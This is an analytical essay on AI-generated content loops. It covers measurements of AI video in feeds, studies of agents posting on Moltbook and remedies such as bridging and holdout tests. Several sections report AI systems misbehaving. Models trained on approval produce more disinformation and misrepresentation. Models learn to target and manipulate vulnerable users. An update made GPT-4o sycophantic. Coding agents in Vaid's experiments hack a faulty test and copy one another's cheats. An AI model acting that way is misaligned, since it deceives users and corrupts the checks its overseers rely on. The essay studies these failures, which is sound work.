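A platform might still lose money by not regulating AI-generated content. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which unregulated use of generative AI can distort the mix of content so much that both engagement and the platform's profit fall. According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, has named managing AI slop as a priority for 2026. But a platform that judges the problem by engagement will notice only the slop that drives people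 away.

### How much AI-generated video feeds carry

Coignion and colleagues estimate that people generate about 6.2 billion AI videos in 2026, based on their own measurements of two services and figures published by six other providers. Elon Musk's Grok Imagine accounts for about 3.8 billion of these, and Veo in Google's Flow tool for about 660 million. The total is probably too low because other providers publish no figures. It also doesn't measure how many videos reach feeds, since many people generate a clip and never post it.

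The most widely quoted figure for feeds comes from Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, which appeared in June 2026. Kapwing sells video-editing software, so it has a commercial interest in attracting attention from people who make videos. It collected two separate TikTok samples and compared one of them with an earlier test on YouTube:

| Sample | Videos | Counted as AI slop |
|---|---|---|
| "For You" feed of one new TikTok account | 500 | 294 (59%) |
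| Shorts feed of one new YouTube account | 500 | 104 (21%) |
| Pages for popular TikTok tags in 20 categories | 10,742 | 1.3% (Fashion) to 57.4% (Kids) |

*TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that the 59 percent comes from a single account, so it is not a share of the 10,742 videos.

If those 500 videos were a random sample of what new users see, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. But the feed may have adapted to the tester, who could have paused on clips to decide whether AI had made them. Kapwing doesn't report how long its tester stayed on each video and didn't repeat the test with other accounts, so the true margin is unknown. The comparison with YouTube has the same weakness. The YouTube test was also earlier, so part of the gap could reflect the growth of AI video between the two tests.

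The definition is also broader than the word "slop" suggests. Kapwing describes slop as careless and low in quality, but it counted every video with obviously AI-generated visuals, which would include carefully made ones. Jonathan Laramy, for instance, makes history videos with an AI-generated presenter called Chloe. He describes them as a careful alternative to competitors' error-filled videos, although viewers have found historical mistakes in his too. Kapwing's method would also have missed AI videos that looked real. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) argues that slop depends on human judgement as well as on the features of the content, so even a perfect AI detector couldn't count it.

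The share of AI videos varied widely between tag pages. It was about a third each for science and education, health, and history, but below 2 percent for fitness, music and fashion. Kapwing's testers classed 97 of the 100 videos they checked under #cartoonkids as slop, but only about one in ten under #babytok. These pages show what TikTok features under a tag, so the share of AI videos that children watch could be higher or lower.

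One video from the children's sample showed *Sesame Street* characters in a counting lesson where the numbers didn't match the cookies. Its description contained dozens of search terms, much like the titles of the Elsagate videos. The comments were full of short, meaningless strings of letters, which Kapwing says increased the video's visibility. Genuine complaints may also increase visibility where the ranking rewards comments. Kapwing cites the BBC journalist Joe Tidy, who has noticed that comments attacking an AI-generated post often get far more likes than the post.

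*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), an independent study by the research group AI Forensics, examined TikTok and Instagram search results for a few hashtags in three EU countries over several days in June 2025. The team warned that its figures apply only to those searches. The study measured something different from Kapwing's test and took place almost a year earlier, so it can't confirm or refute the 59 percent.

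TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, according to Kapwing. That count doesn't show how much time people spend watching them, since a few thousand hits take up more viewing time than a billion uploads that nobody sees. The share of all viewing time that goes to AI-generated videos, broken down by viewers' age, would be more useful, and TikTok could measure it more easily than outsiders can.

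### Feeds made entirely of AI video

In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched Sora, both feeds in which every video was AI-generated. OpenAI hoped to win some of the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that goes to short videos on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

Vibes began as part of the Meta AI app. Users write a prompt to create a video, or "remix" someone else's by editing its prompt or changing its image or music. According to Meta's *Bringing Vibes to Europe* (2025), the feed becomes more personalised over time, and users can also post their videos to Instagram and Facebook.

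Remixing makes successful videos much easier to imitate, because a viewer on Vibes can start from the video itself and make a variation without leaving the app. The more often the feed shows a video, the more people can remix it, so exposure can increase the supply of similar videos. This could produce playful collaboration as easily as slop, and Meta promotes remixing as a way for friends to create things together.

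Meta has released few figures about how people use Vibes. In November 2025 it announced that media generation in the app had grown more than tenfold since launch, but it gave no starting number. The figure also measures what people made, not what they watched. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, asked whether the TikTok model can work when nearly everyone involved is a bot.

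By February 2026, Meta was testing Vibes as a standalone app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). Meta cited "strong early traction" as the reason for the test in a statement quoted in Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed*. The app shows videos from people and from what Meta's help page calls "AI profiles".

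Vibes was still running on 13 September 2026, when the video-tool company Magic Hour checked Meta's product page for its guide *Meta AI Vibes*. The page listed no scheme for paying creators. Without one, the break-even calculation doesn't apply within Vibes, though people could earn money by posting the same videos elsewhere.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was shutting down its Sora app, six months after launching it. Coignion and colleagues had been recording the app's public feed and counted 3.3 million videos in 54 days, or about 61,000 a day. If each lasted ten seconds, one day's videos would take a week to watch without a break.

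*Measured from the feed* treats the closure as a sign that the cost of generating video can restrain its growth. A cent's worth of electricity per clip matters little to someone who posts a thousand clips, but a company that generates billions also has to pay for the hardware. If it charges users less than the videos cost to make, they seem almost free only while the company is willing to cover the difference. The company's budget can then stop production, but because of what the videos cost and not because of their value.

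### Models trained on an audience's approval

Someone who posts AI slop can use view counts to decide which prompts to reuse. A developer can also train the model itself on the audience's choices, so that it writes in the style that gets the most engagement without being prompted to.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which each have about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained the models separately to write sales pitches, election campaign statements and social media posts, and told them to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the audience by playing 20 people with different biographies.

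For the social media task, El and Zou used 1,024 news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. The model wrote two posts about each training article, and the 20 simulated readers gave their thoughts and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the post that most readers chose, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the readers' thoughts about both posts. Neither method rewarded the model for matching the article.

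In the evaluation, simulated readers chose between posts from the trained model and posts from the original one. The excess win rate is the trained model's share of these choices minus 50 percent. GPT-4o then checked the posts for disinformation.

| Model and training | Excess win rate | Posts with disinformation | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | – | 1.66% | – |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +5.4 points | 3.97% | +139% |
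| Qwen, text feedback | +7.5 points | 4.79% | +189% |
| Llama, before training | – | 7.78% | – |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +2.8 points | 6.64% | −15% |
| Llama, text feedback | +2.4 points | 5.53% | −29% |

With its largest gain, Qwen won about 57.5 percent of choices instead of half, while the number of its posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so training on approval doesn't always make a model less truthful. But Llama's disinformation rate after training was still higher than Qwen's.

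Some of the errors were small. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and a post by a trained model put the number at 80. "Disinformation" normally implies intent to deceive, which the check didn't measure.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers who had demographic profiles, such as age and income, instead of biographies. With text feedback, Qwen's disinformation rose by 77 percent, compared with 189 percent with biographies, and Llama's fell by 3 percent. With rejection fine-tuning, disinformation fell for both models.

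The findings were more consistent in the other tasks. Populist language in campaign statements and misrepresentation in sales pitches increased for both models, with both training methods and both audiences. Across all measures, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the first audience and 13 of 20 with the second.

El and Zou validated each automated check on only 20 examples, which is too few when the behavior occurs in a few percent of posts. If the check wrongly flagged one accurate post in 100, those mistakes would make up more than half of Qwen's original 1.66 percent. But a constant error rate would mostly cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, so it wouldn't explain the increase. El and Zou repeated the checks three times, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

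El and Zou tested only the sales task with real people. Participants compared pitches Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback, and chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), which closely matched the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated audience predicted which pitches people would like, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the less accurate social media posts. El and Zou note that real readers can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented details, which might reduce the problem.

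El and Zou also tried to train one of OpenAI's models through its paid service. OpenAI blocks training on election content, so it rejected the election task, but they found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract engagement.

#### Targeting the users who respond

The simulated readers in *Moloch's Bargain* voted as a group, so the model had to appeal to most of them. A chatbot talks to one person at a time, so it can treat each one differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings.

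The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. In one setting, a model learned to encourage harmful behavior, such as drug use, in users who would reward it for doing so. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable. Everyone rates honest answers 0.6 on average, while vulnerable users rate manipulative answers 0.9 and the rest rate them 0.1.

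| Behavior | Total rating from 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 600 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 116 |
| Manipulative only with the 20 vulnerable users | 606 |

Targeting raises the total by only 1 percent, but training can still favor it if the model can tell the two groups apart. A company looking at the average rating would see a slight improvement. Averages also make it hard for researchers to detect harm to a small minority of YouTube viewers, but here the system has learned to find the minority.

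Williams and colleagues tried safety training and filtering out bad answers with other language models. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, as in El and Zou's social media task, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can teach a model but not how often models in products learn it.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

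OpenAI has reported a case in which it trained a model partly on real users' approval. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI published no test that separated the effects of these changes, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause.

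Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and people in a small live test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked flattery, and it released the model. As in YouTube's and Facebook's short experiments, users' early reactions favored a choice the company later regretted.

OpenAI noticed the problem within days, partly because the flattery was obvious and reached many people. A model that behaved badly with only 2 percent of its users, in ways those users rewarded, would produce far fewer complaints.

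## AI agents that keep posting without human direction

Someone who publishes AI slop still decides when to make the next batch, but an AI agent can take over that decision, posting whenever its program activates it. The largest public example is Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026. Its rules let only AI agents post, and people can only watch. It works much like Reddit. Agents write posts in topic-based communities, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. The votes an agent receives add up to a score called karma.

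### How a scheduled agent works

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays running in the background on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how it connects to Moltbook. OpenClaw includes a scheduler called the heartbeat, which wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a list of recurring tasks. When an owner installs Moltbook as an add-on, its instructions tell the agent to add a task to that list. If 30 minutes have passed since its last visit, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's website, follows it and records the time. The agent then looks at the feed, may comment or post, and goes back to waiting.

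The owner has to verify the agent once, by email and with a post on X, and needn't do anything after that. Since the agent downloads the checklist again on each visit, Moltbook can change what all its agents do by editing one file. On 5 February 2026, for example, it shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes, which raised the number of visits from 6 a day to 48. For agents on this schedule,

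posts per day = agents × visits per day × share of visits that lead to a post

If 100,000 agents visit 48 times a day and post on one visit in 100, they produce 48,000 posts a day. This calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone read or liked their earlier posts.

### Forty days of posts and comments

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. Nearly 60 percent of posts received no comments. On the rest, the first comment typically arrived within 55 seconds, but in 91.4 percent of those threads the original poster never commented. Of all comments, 97.3 percent received no upvotes.

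The team compared some of its figures with earlier research on human platforms:

| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who comment in their own threads | 8.6% | 30–40% on Reddit |
| Interactions that go both ways | 3.3% | 30–60% in online communities |
| Downvotes on posts | 0.6% as many as upvotes | 10–20% of votes on Reddit |

Communities rarely stayed on topic. The chess community contained nothing about chess, and the travel community contained nothing about travel. A language model trained to recognise arguments found no argumentative connection between 64.6 percent of comments and the posts they answered. The model was trained on human debates, so it may have missed connections that agents express differently.

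These figures reflect the checklist as much as the agents. Until March, the checklist had no step for reading replies to one's own posts or for upvoting, so an agent that followed it exactly would do neither. The 30-minute schedule can't explain all the activity, because among the 100 most active accounts still running near the end, about a quarter of the gaps between consecutive actions were shorter than a second. The busiest account had posted or commented 58,995 times. Accounts like these probably ran scripts that posted in bursts.

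#### Six changes to the rules

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to find six changes, then compared activity before and after each:

| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
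| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day activity fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts fell by 83% a day |
| 25 February | Puzzles before posting, and looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160% |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with a warning against posting for the sake of it | Posts fell by 48% |

They concluded that hard limits change behavior immediately, while agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. For example, Moltbook's general instructions had long recommended upvoting, but agents rarely did it. After the March checklist included an instruction to upvote whatever they enjoyed, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. The same checklist included the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and the number of posts roughly halved.

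The mechanism makes this conclusion plausible, but several of the comparisons are weaker than they appear. The February limits allowed new agents 20 comments on their first day, but the average fell from about 29 to fewer than one, far below the limit. Many accounts that posted but never commented may have joined at the same time, which would also have lowered the average. The comparison for the ban on cryptocurrency promotion has a similar problem. Posts of every kind dropped by about 80 percent, and the share of posts promoting cryptocurrency in the main community fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. The team had only four days of data after the March change and no comparison group of agents still using the old checklist.

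### Human-like patterns

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* that Moltbook resembles a human network in many ways. They followed it for over eight months, until 6 October, and collected 4.2 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. As on human platforms, a few posts received a huge number of comments while most received hardly any, and interest in a post faded with age at about the rate researchers had measured on Twitter. However, a post with ten times as many comments as another has about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

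In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) analyzed data from Moltbook's first three and a half days and found that a chain of about three replies could already connect almost any two agents. That is a little shorter than the chains of friends on Facebook in the early 2010s. But 93.5 percent of comments had no reply, and 34.1 percent of all messages were exact copies of others. Seven texts made up 16.1 percent of messages. Holtz points out that short chains can arise without agents socializing, since they need only a sparse network with a few long-range links. If a thousand agents each comment on the same post and ignore one another, any two of them are only two steps apart.

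Agents also show some signs of forming communities. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorted posts from the first days into six broad themes, including agents' identity, building tools and security. It found clusters of agents that interacted with one another, but few lasting exchanges between pairs. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that agents share expectations about what belongs where. In communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency, it found 886 different posts discussing the token spam flooding the site. About a third of them complained about it. One agent wrote that every other post was spam, with "zero actual conversations".

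These findings are compatible with those of Zerhoudi and colleagues. Researchers can measure how comments are distributed across posts without reading the comments, so a network can be shaped like a human one even when most of its messages go unanswered.

### What a recommender can learn about an agent

A feed narrows a person's viewing by learning what that person responds to. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tested whether this works on Moltbook's agents. They gave nine recommendation methods nine weeks of activity and had each one predict which new communities an agent would post or comment in during the tenth week. The score below is the average share of those communities that appeared among a method's ten suggestions:

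| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Suggest communities that often share members with the agent's current ones | 2.4% |
| Suggest the most popular communities | 2.3% |
| Learn a hidden profile of each agent's tastes | 1.5% |
| Match the agent's description of itself | 0.1% |

All the scores are low, partly because most agents had tried very few communities. Lack of data can't fully explain this, because even for agents with at least 100 recorded actions, the profile method scored only 0.24 percent, compared with 0.84 percent for the method based on shared members. Letting the data age by up to four weeks made no difference, whereas predictions on human platforms get worse as the data age because people's tastes drift.

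The DeepMind model of narrowing requires a viewer whose interests change with exposure. Many of these agents retain little from one session to the next, so seeing an alarming post today may not affect what they respond to tomorrow. A feed could still become repetitive by showing them all the same popular communities, but they would have few individual preferences for it to reinforce. The test used old records, which show where agents posted but not what they saw, and a live feed might influence them more.

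### Whether upvotes changed what agents wrote

Karma gives agents a score they could pursue, but studies disagree on how closely it tracks an agent's number of followers. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation, while *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a moderate one of 0.43. Neither result shows whether agents change their behavior to gain more karma.

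Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this directly. They split each agent's posts into consecutive batches, for example of ten, and picked out the best- and worst-scoring 30 percent of each batch. They then measured how the agent's next batch compared in meaning with these two groups:

net progress = movement away from the worst posts + movement toward the best posts

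If an agent learned from votes, and its best posts were about pottery and its worst about water scares, it would write more about pottery next time and its net progress would be positive. Average net progress was close to zero, and the results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so votes seemed to have no influence on what agents wrote next.

The votes may have been too sparse to learn from. More than half the posts in the larger dataset had no upvotes, so the three "best" posts in a batch of ten may often have had no more upvotes than the rest. The agents in the test didn't respond to the votes they received, but they might respond to a stronger signal.

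Feng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Among the agents with the most karma, about 60 percent of posts came after the agent's most-upvoted one, which they interpret as a response to the reward. But if the most-upvoted post fell at a random point in an agent's history, about half of the posts would come after it. For agents with middling karma, the share was only about 35 percent. Moltbook's audience was also largest in its first weeks, so posts had the best chance of collecting votes then, and an agent whose most-upvoted post came early had more time to post afterward.

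They also found that the writing of 71 percent of agents matched their profiles less closely after their most popular post. But agents drifted from their profiles over time anyway, and the spread of token posts, which are mostly code, would add to the effect. The study didn't compare similar agents that did and didn't receive votes, so it can't show that upvotes caused either change.

### Metrics and timers

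Feeds and uploaders of AI slop keep producing content because earlier content was rewarded. An agent scheduled to run every half-hour can keep producing content without that reward, even after people stop paying attention.

Suppose an agent makes 60 new posts after every hit and none after a flop. Then, on average,

next batch = this batch × share of hits × 60

If each hit leads to an average of 60 new posts and 2 percent of posts are hits, a batch of 100 posts leads to 120, then 144, and the batches keep growing. If half the audience leaves and the share of hits falls to 1 percent, a batch of 100 leads to 60 posts, then 36, and after ten rounds the average is less than one post. By contrast, a hundred agents that each post once a day on a timer produce 100 posts a day in both cases.

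Moltbook partly fits the timer pattern. De Marzo and colleagues report that the number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week and then fell to less than a tenth of that. In October the site was still receiving about 10,000 new posts a day, compared with an average of about 33,000 in its first 40 days. Moltbook's audience is the same agents that post, so output and audience had to fall together to some extent. But posting fell much less than the number of active agents, as one would expect if the remaining agents posted whether or not anyone was there to respond.

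A timer can keep an agent producing empty posts, but it can't by itself make those posts more extreme because, unlike an engagement metric, it gives the agent no information about which posts did well.

Some of Moltbook's output fits neither description. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the site offers no reward for taking part, yet 64 percent of the posts in its largest community were attempts to create cryptocurrency tokens. In the larger of Feng and colleagues' counts, such posts made up 57 percent of everything on the site, and 96 percent on 9 February. Each contains a line of code, such as an order to create 100 units of a token called "claw". The code doesn't mention votes or readers, so the incentive is to post as often as possible, whatever readers think. The hope of profit could have kept owners' agents posting even if the tokens turned out to be worthless. These posts, though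 they say little, are therefore poor evidence that agents post for no reason.

Earlier output can also influence later output without any score. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied agents that left notes for one another on a small public wiki. The wiki had no index, only a list of recent edits. When an agent wrote on a page new to it, its chance of choosing a given page roughly matched that page's share of the list. Writing on a page moved it back to the top, where the next agent would see it. A simple model reproduced the crowding onto a few pages by having each newcomer open a new page 26 percent of the time and otherwise pick one of the last 100 edits at random. Copying determined where the agents wrote, but they had come to the wiki because each had a task to finish.

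### Cheating that spreads between agents

Votes on Moltbook had little to do with the agents' tasks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how coding agents responded to a more relevant signal, whether a system had accepted a teammate's work. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code to recognise the test and return the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report that the test was faulty.

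Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared file of everyone's earlier submissions, each marked "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

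Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when Vaid removed it from the team version. Describing how the system awarded its reward was therefore enough to change what agents did, even though the rule against cheating stayed in place.

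Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw one still copied it. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat looks like permission, and that any cheat, even a rejected one, shows agents a method that works when every honest solution fails. The experiments support both explanations, because changing only the label from "accepted" to something less favourable made copying much rarer but didn't end it.

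To test how far cheating would spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with a planted cheater. Agents could see the previous code of six neighbors, this time with no labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. The share was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2 percent among the rest. When planted honest agents warned the others about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12 percent.

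The effect had limits. On a second problem, every agent in the networks followed the rules. In a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. That gap mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary work, or whether agents would copy a sensational post as readily as a piece of code.

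One agent's reward can change what another agent does, which matters for self-perpetuating output. On YouTube, uploaders copied the reply girls after seeing their success. Agents with a shared record can copy a rewarded agent within one round, with no change to the underlying model.

### From feeds to autonomous systems

The evidence on feeds supports a more general argument about autonomous systems. A system is likely to keep producing output after that output has stopped being worth having if it meets four conditions:

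- **A measured reward.** Something countable, such as views or passed tests, stands in for value.
- **Cheap output.** Another attempt costs little, so most attempts can fail.
- **Results that shape the next action.** The system, or whoever runs it, does more of what scored well.
- **No stopping rule.** No budget, limit or test of value ends the process.

The cases so far meet these conditions to different degrees:

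| System | Measured reward | Cheap output | Results shape the next action | No stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-ranked feed | Yes | Yes | Yes, through retraining | Yes, until the viewer leaves |
| Uploader of AI slop | Yes, where platforms pay for views | Yes | Yes, by copying hits | Partly, since the uploader may quit |
| Scheduled agent on Moltbook | Weak | Yes | Little sign of it | Yes, until the owner steps in |
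| Account that creates tokens | Yes, for posting itself | Yes | Unknown | Yes, until the owner steps in |
| Coding teams in Vaid's experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes, even between agents | No, the rounds were fixed |

Moltbook shows that a system can keep going without all four conditions. Easily produced output and the lack of a stopping rule are enough if a timer starts each run. The reward and the response to results push the output toward whatever scores well. A scheduled agent with no effective reward may post the same bland greeting for months. If it has a reward and can learn from it, it may move toward alarming water videos, or toward code that passes a test without solving the problem.

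None of the agent systems in the table clearly meets all four conditions, so the argument is partly a prediction, but the parts exist separately. OpenClaw can run an agent on a schedule, video platforms provide view counts and payments, and training on an audience's approval can teach a model to write what the audience chooses. An owner could connect these parts by telling an agent to check its views every half-hour and make more of whatever got the most views.

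An agent that meets all four conditions might still be very useful. For example, it could answer plumbing questions, earn money for each leak it helps to fix and keep improving its answers. Value falls only when output can earn the reward without being useful, as happened with clicks on YouTube and passed tests in Vaid's experiments. The four conditions explain why nothing inside the system then stops it from producing more.

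### Objections to the argument

Computing costs limit how much agents post, because an agent has to run a language model on every visit. If each visit cost one cent, an agent that made 48 visits a day would cost its owner about $14 a month. A hundred thousand such agents would cost $1.4 million a month, but that total would be spread across their owners. Costs therefore stop an agent only when its owner notices the bill and decides the posts aren't worth it, which is less likely if the posts earn money. Many owners may have stopped their agents because of the cost. Of the Moltbook agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7 percent had been inactive for more than two days when Zerhoudi and colleagues finished collecting data, though the records don't show why.

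Platforms can also limit how much each account can post, but this caps a person's total output only if they can't easily open more accounts. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. With a limit of three posts a day per agent, someone with 88 agents could still publish 264 posts a day. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly every X account linked to an agent was linked to only one. They studied agents with public profiles, while Wiz counted all registered agents, most of which never posted, so the number of active agents per person remains unclear.

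The objection that audiences leave is stronger for agents that follow metrics than for agents that post on timers. If people tire of a format, its views fall and an agent that follows views will drop it, as in the example with the shrinking batches. But the agent may move to another format that gets a reaction, and the viewers who stay may be those least able to stop watching. In a network of agents, the audience may not tire at all. More than half of the first comments on Moltbook arrived within a minute, and *MoltGraph* (2026) describes a site shaped by a small number of very productive agents and "highly reactive interaction loops". An agent that measured its success by comments could be learning mainly from other agents' schedules.

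Another objection is that agents can have richer goals than a feed. An agent could read its last ten posts, notice that nobody needed them and stop, whereas a recommender has no way to conclude that a viewer has had enough. Li, Han and Zhang expect that agents with lasting memory and the ability to plan could develop stable preferences, which most of Moltbook's agents seemed to lack. Posts also dropped after Moltbook told agents not to post out of habit, which suggests that they can show some restraint when instructed to. Claude Opus 5.5 kept to the rules under the same conditions that led other models to cheat, so the four conditions don't determine what an agent will do.

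This is the strongest reason to doubt that agents will behave like feeds, but a richer goal helps only if the agent still follows it when a simpler reward favors doing something else. The agents that cheated in Vaid's experiments had been told to solve the problem and not to bypass the tests. Most followed those instructions when they worked alone, but abandoned them after seeing that a cheat had been accepted.

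## Ways to stop the loop

Vaid's experiments suggest that a rule alone is a weak safeguard when breaking it earns more reward. Other remedies change what the system rewards, which items it selects, how widely they spread, or when the output stops.

### Changing the objective

#### Surveys and quality signals

Platforms already ask some users what they think of particular posts. Moehring and colleagues explain that few people answer, so platforms train a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would say. They can then add these predictions to the ranking score.

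In the earlier comparison of two tap-water videos, the alarming one scored 0.87 and the calm one 0.75 when a comment had a weight of 10. Suppose the model also predicts that 60 percent of viewers would say the calm video was worth their time, and 40 percent would say so of the alarming one. Adding this prediction with a weight of w gives the calm video a score of 0.75 + 0.6w and the alarming one 0.87 + 0.4w, so the calm video ranks higher once w exceeds 0.6.

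Moehring and colleagues cite research in which combining survey and engagement signals raised people's reported satisfaction. In other studies they cite, ranking for values besides engagement reduced engagement by only a low to moderate amount. But survey answers cost much more to collect than clicks, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Creators could ask fans for good ratings, as they now ask for likes. Surveys can also miss harm to people other than the respondent, depending on the questions.

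A platform can also score the content itself, for instance by ranking posts lower if they contain slurs or insults. People then have to agree on what counts as quality. *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, suggests measures such as authoritativeness and diversity, and recommends public consultation on which sources are authoritative. It also notes that automated detection can't reliably infer intent or keep up with coded language. Uploaders could therefore raise their quality scores by changing little more than their wording.

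#### Bridging

Bridging means favoring content that gets approval from people who usually disagree with one another. Suppose 90 percent of left-leaning users and 10 percent of right-leaning users approve of a partisan post about water prices, while 45 percent of the left-leaning users and 40 percent of the right-leaning users approve of a practical one. If the groups are the same size, the partisan post has the higher average approval, 50 percent against 42.5. If the platform ranks each post by its approval in the less favorable group, the practical post ranks higher, with 40 percent against 10.

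Platforms have made little use of bridging so far, according to Moehring and colleagues. The main example is Community Notes, which selects user-written notes to display beside posts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found that feeds can reduce polarisation, but bridging would do little about material that doesn't divide people politically. For example, left- and right-leaning teenagers may linger on the same sad videos and enjoy the same AI-generated kittens.

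Bridging could also bury posts about a minority's concerns if the majority has no interest in them. A group could game it by running accounts that vote with its opponents for months and then approve the group's own posts.

#### Long-term tests

A platform can keep engagement as its goal but judge changes by whether people still use the service much later. Moehring and colleagues propose "holdout" experiments, in which a group of users gets none of a platform's design changes for at least 12 months.

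Suppose a platform launches 50 changes in a year and each raises use by 0.2 percent in a two-week test. Together they should raise it by about 10.5 percent. If use at the end of the year is only 4 percent higher than in the holdout group, more than half of the apparent gain didn't last.

The comparison can't identify which of the 50 changes failed. It also doesn't measure effects on people outside the platform or on what creators make. A holdout group can also go without safety improvements, as happened in the TikTok control group that included Chase Nasca. A platform would need to give those improvements to everyone, including the holdout group.

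#### Revising the proxy

Optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy can destroy value, but designers can replace the proxy before that happens. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model by letting a person inspect the results at regular intervals and send the machine either a new proxy or a signal to switch off.

Before the first inspection, the machine could give up a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so without further assumptions the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it gives up a good only to gain as much as it can of the goods in the proxy.

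The person then chooses for the proxy the goods that add the most value for the resources used, which is called their sensitivity. Total value is certain to rise if the machine stays close enough to its starting point until the next inspection. The machine can move as far as its speed multiplied by the time between inspections, so one that works twice as fast needs inspections twice as often.

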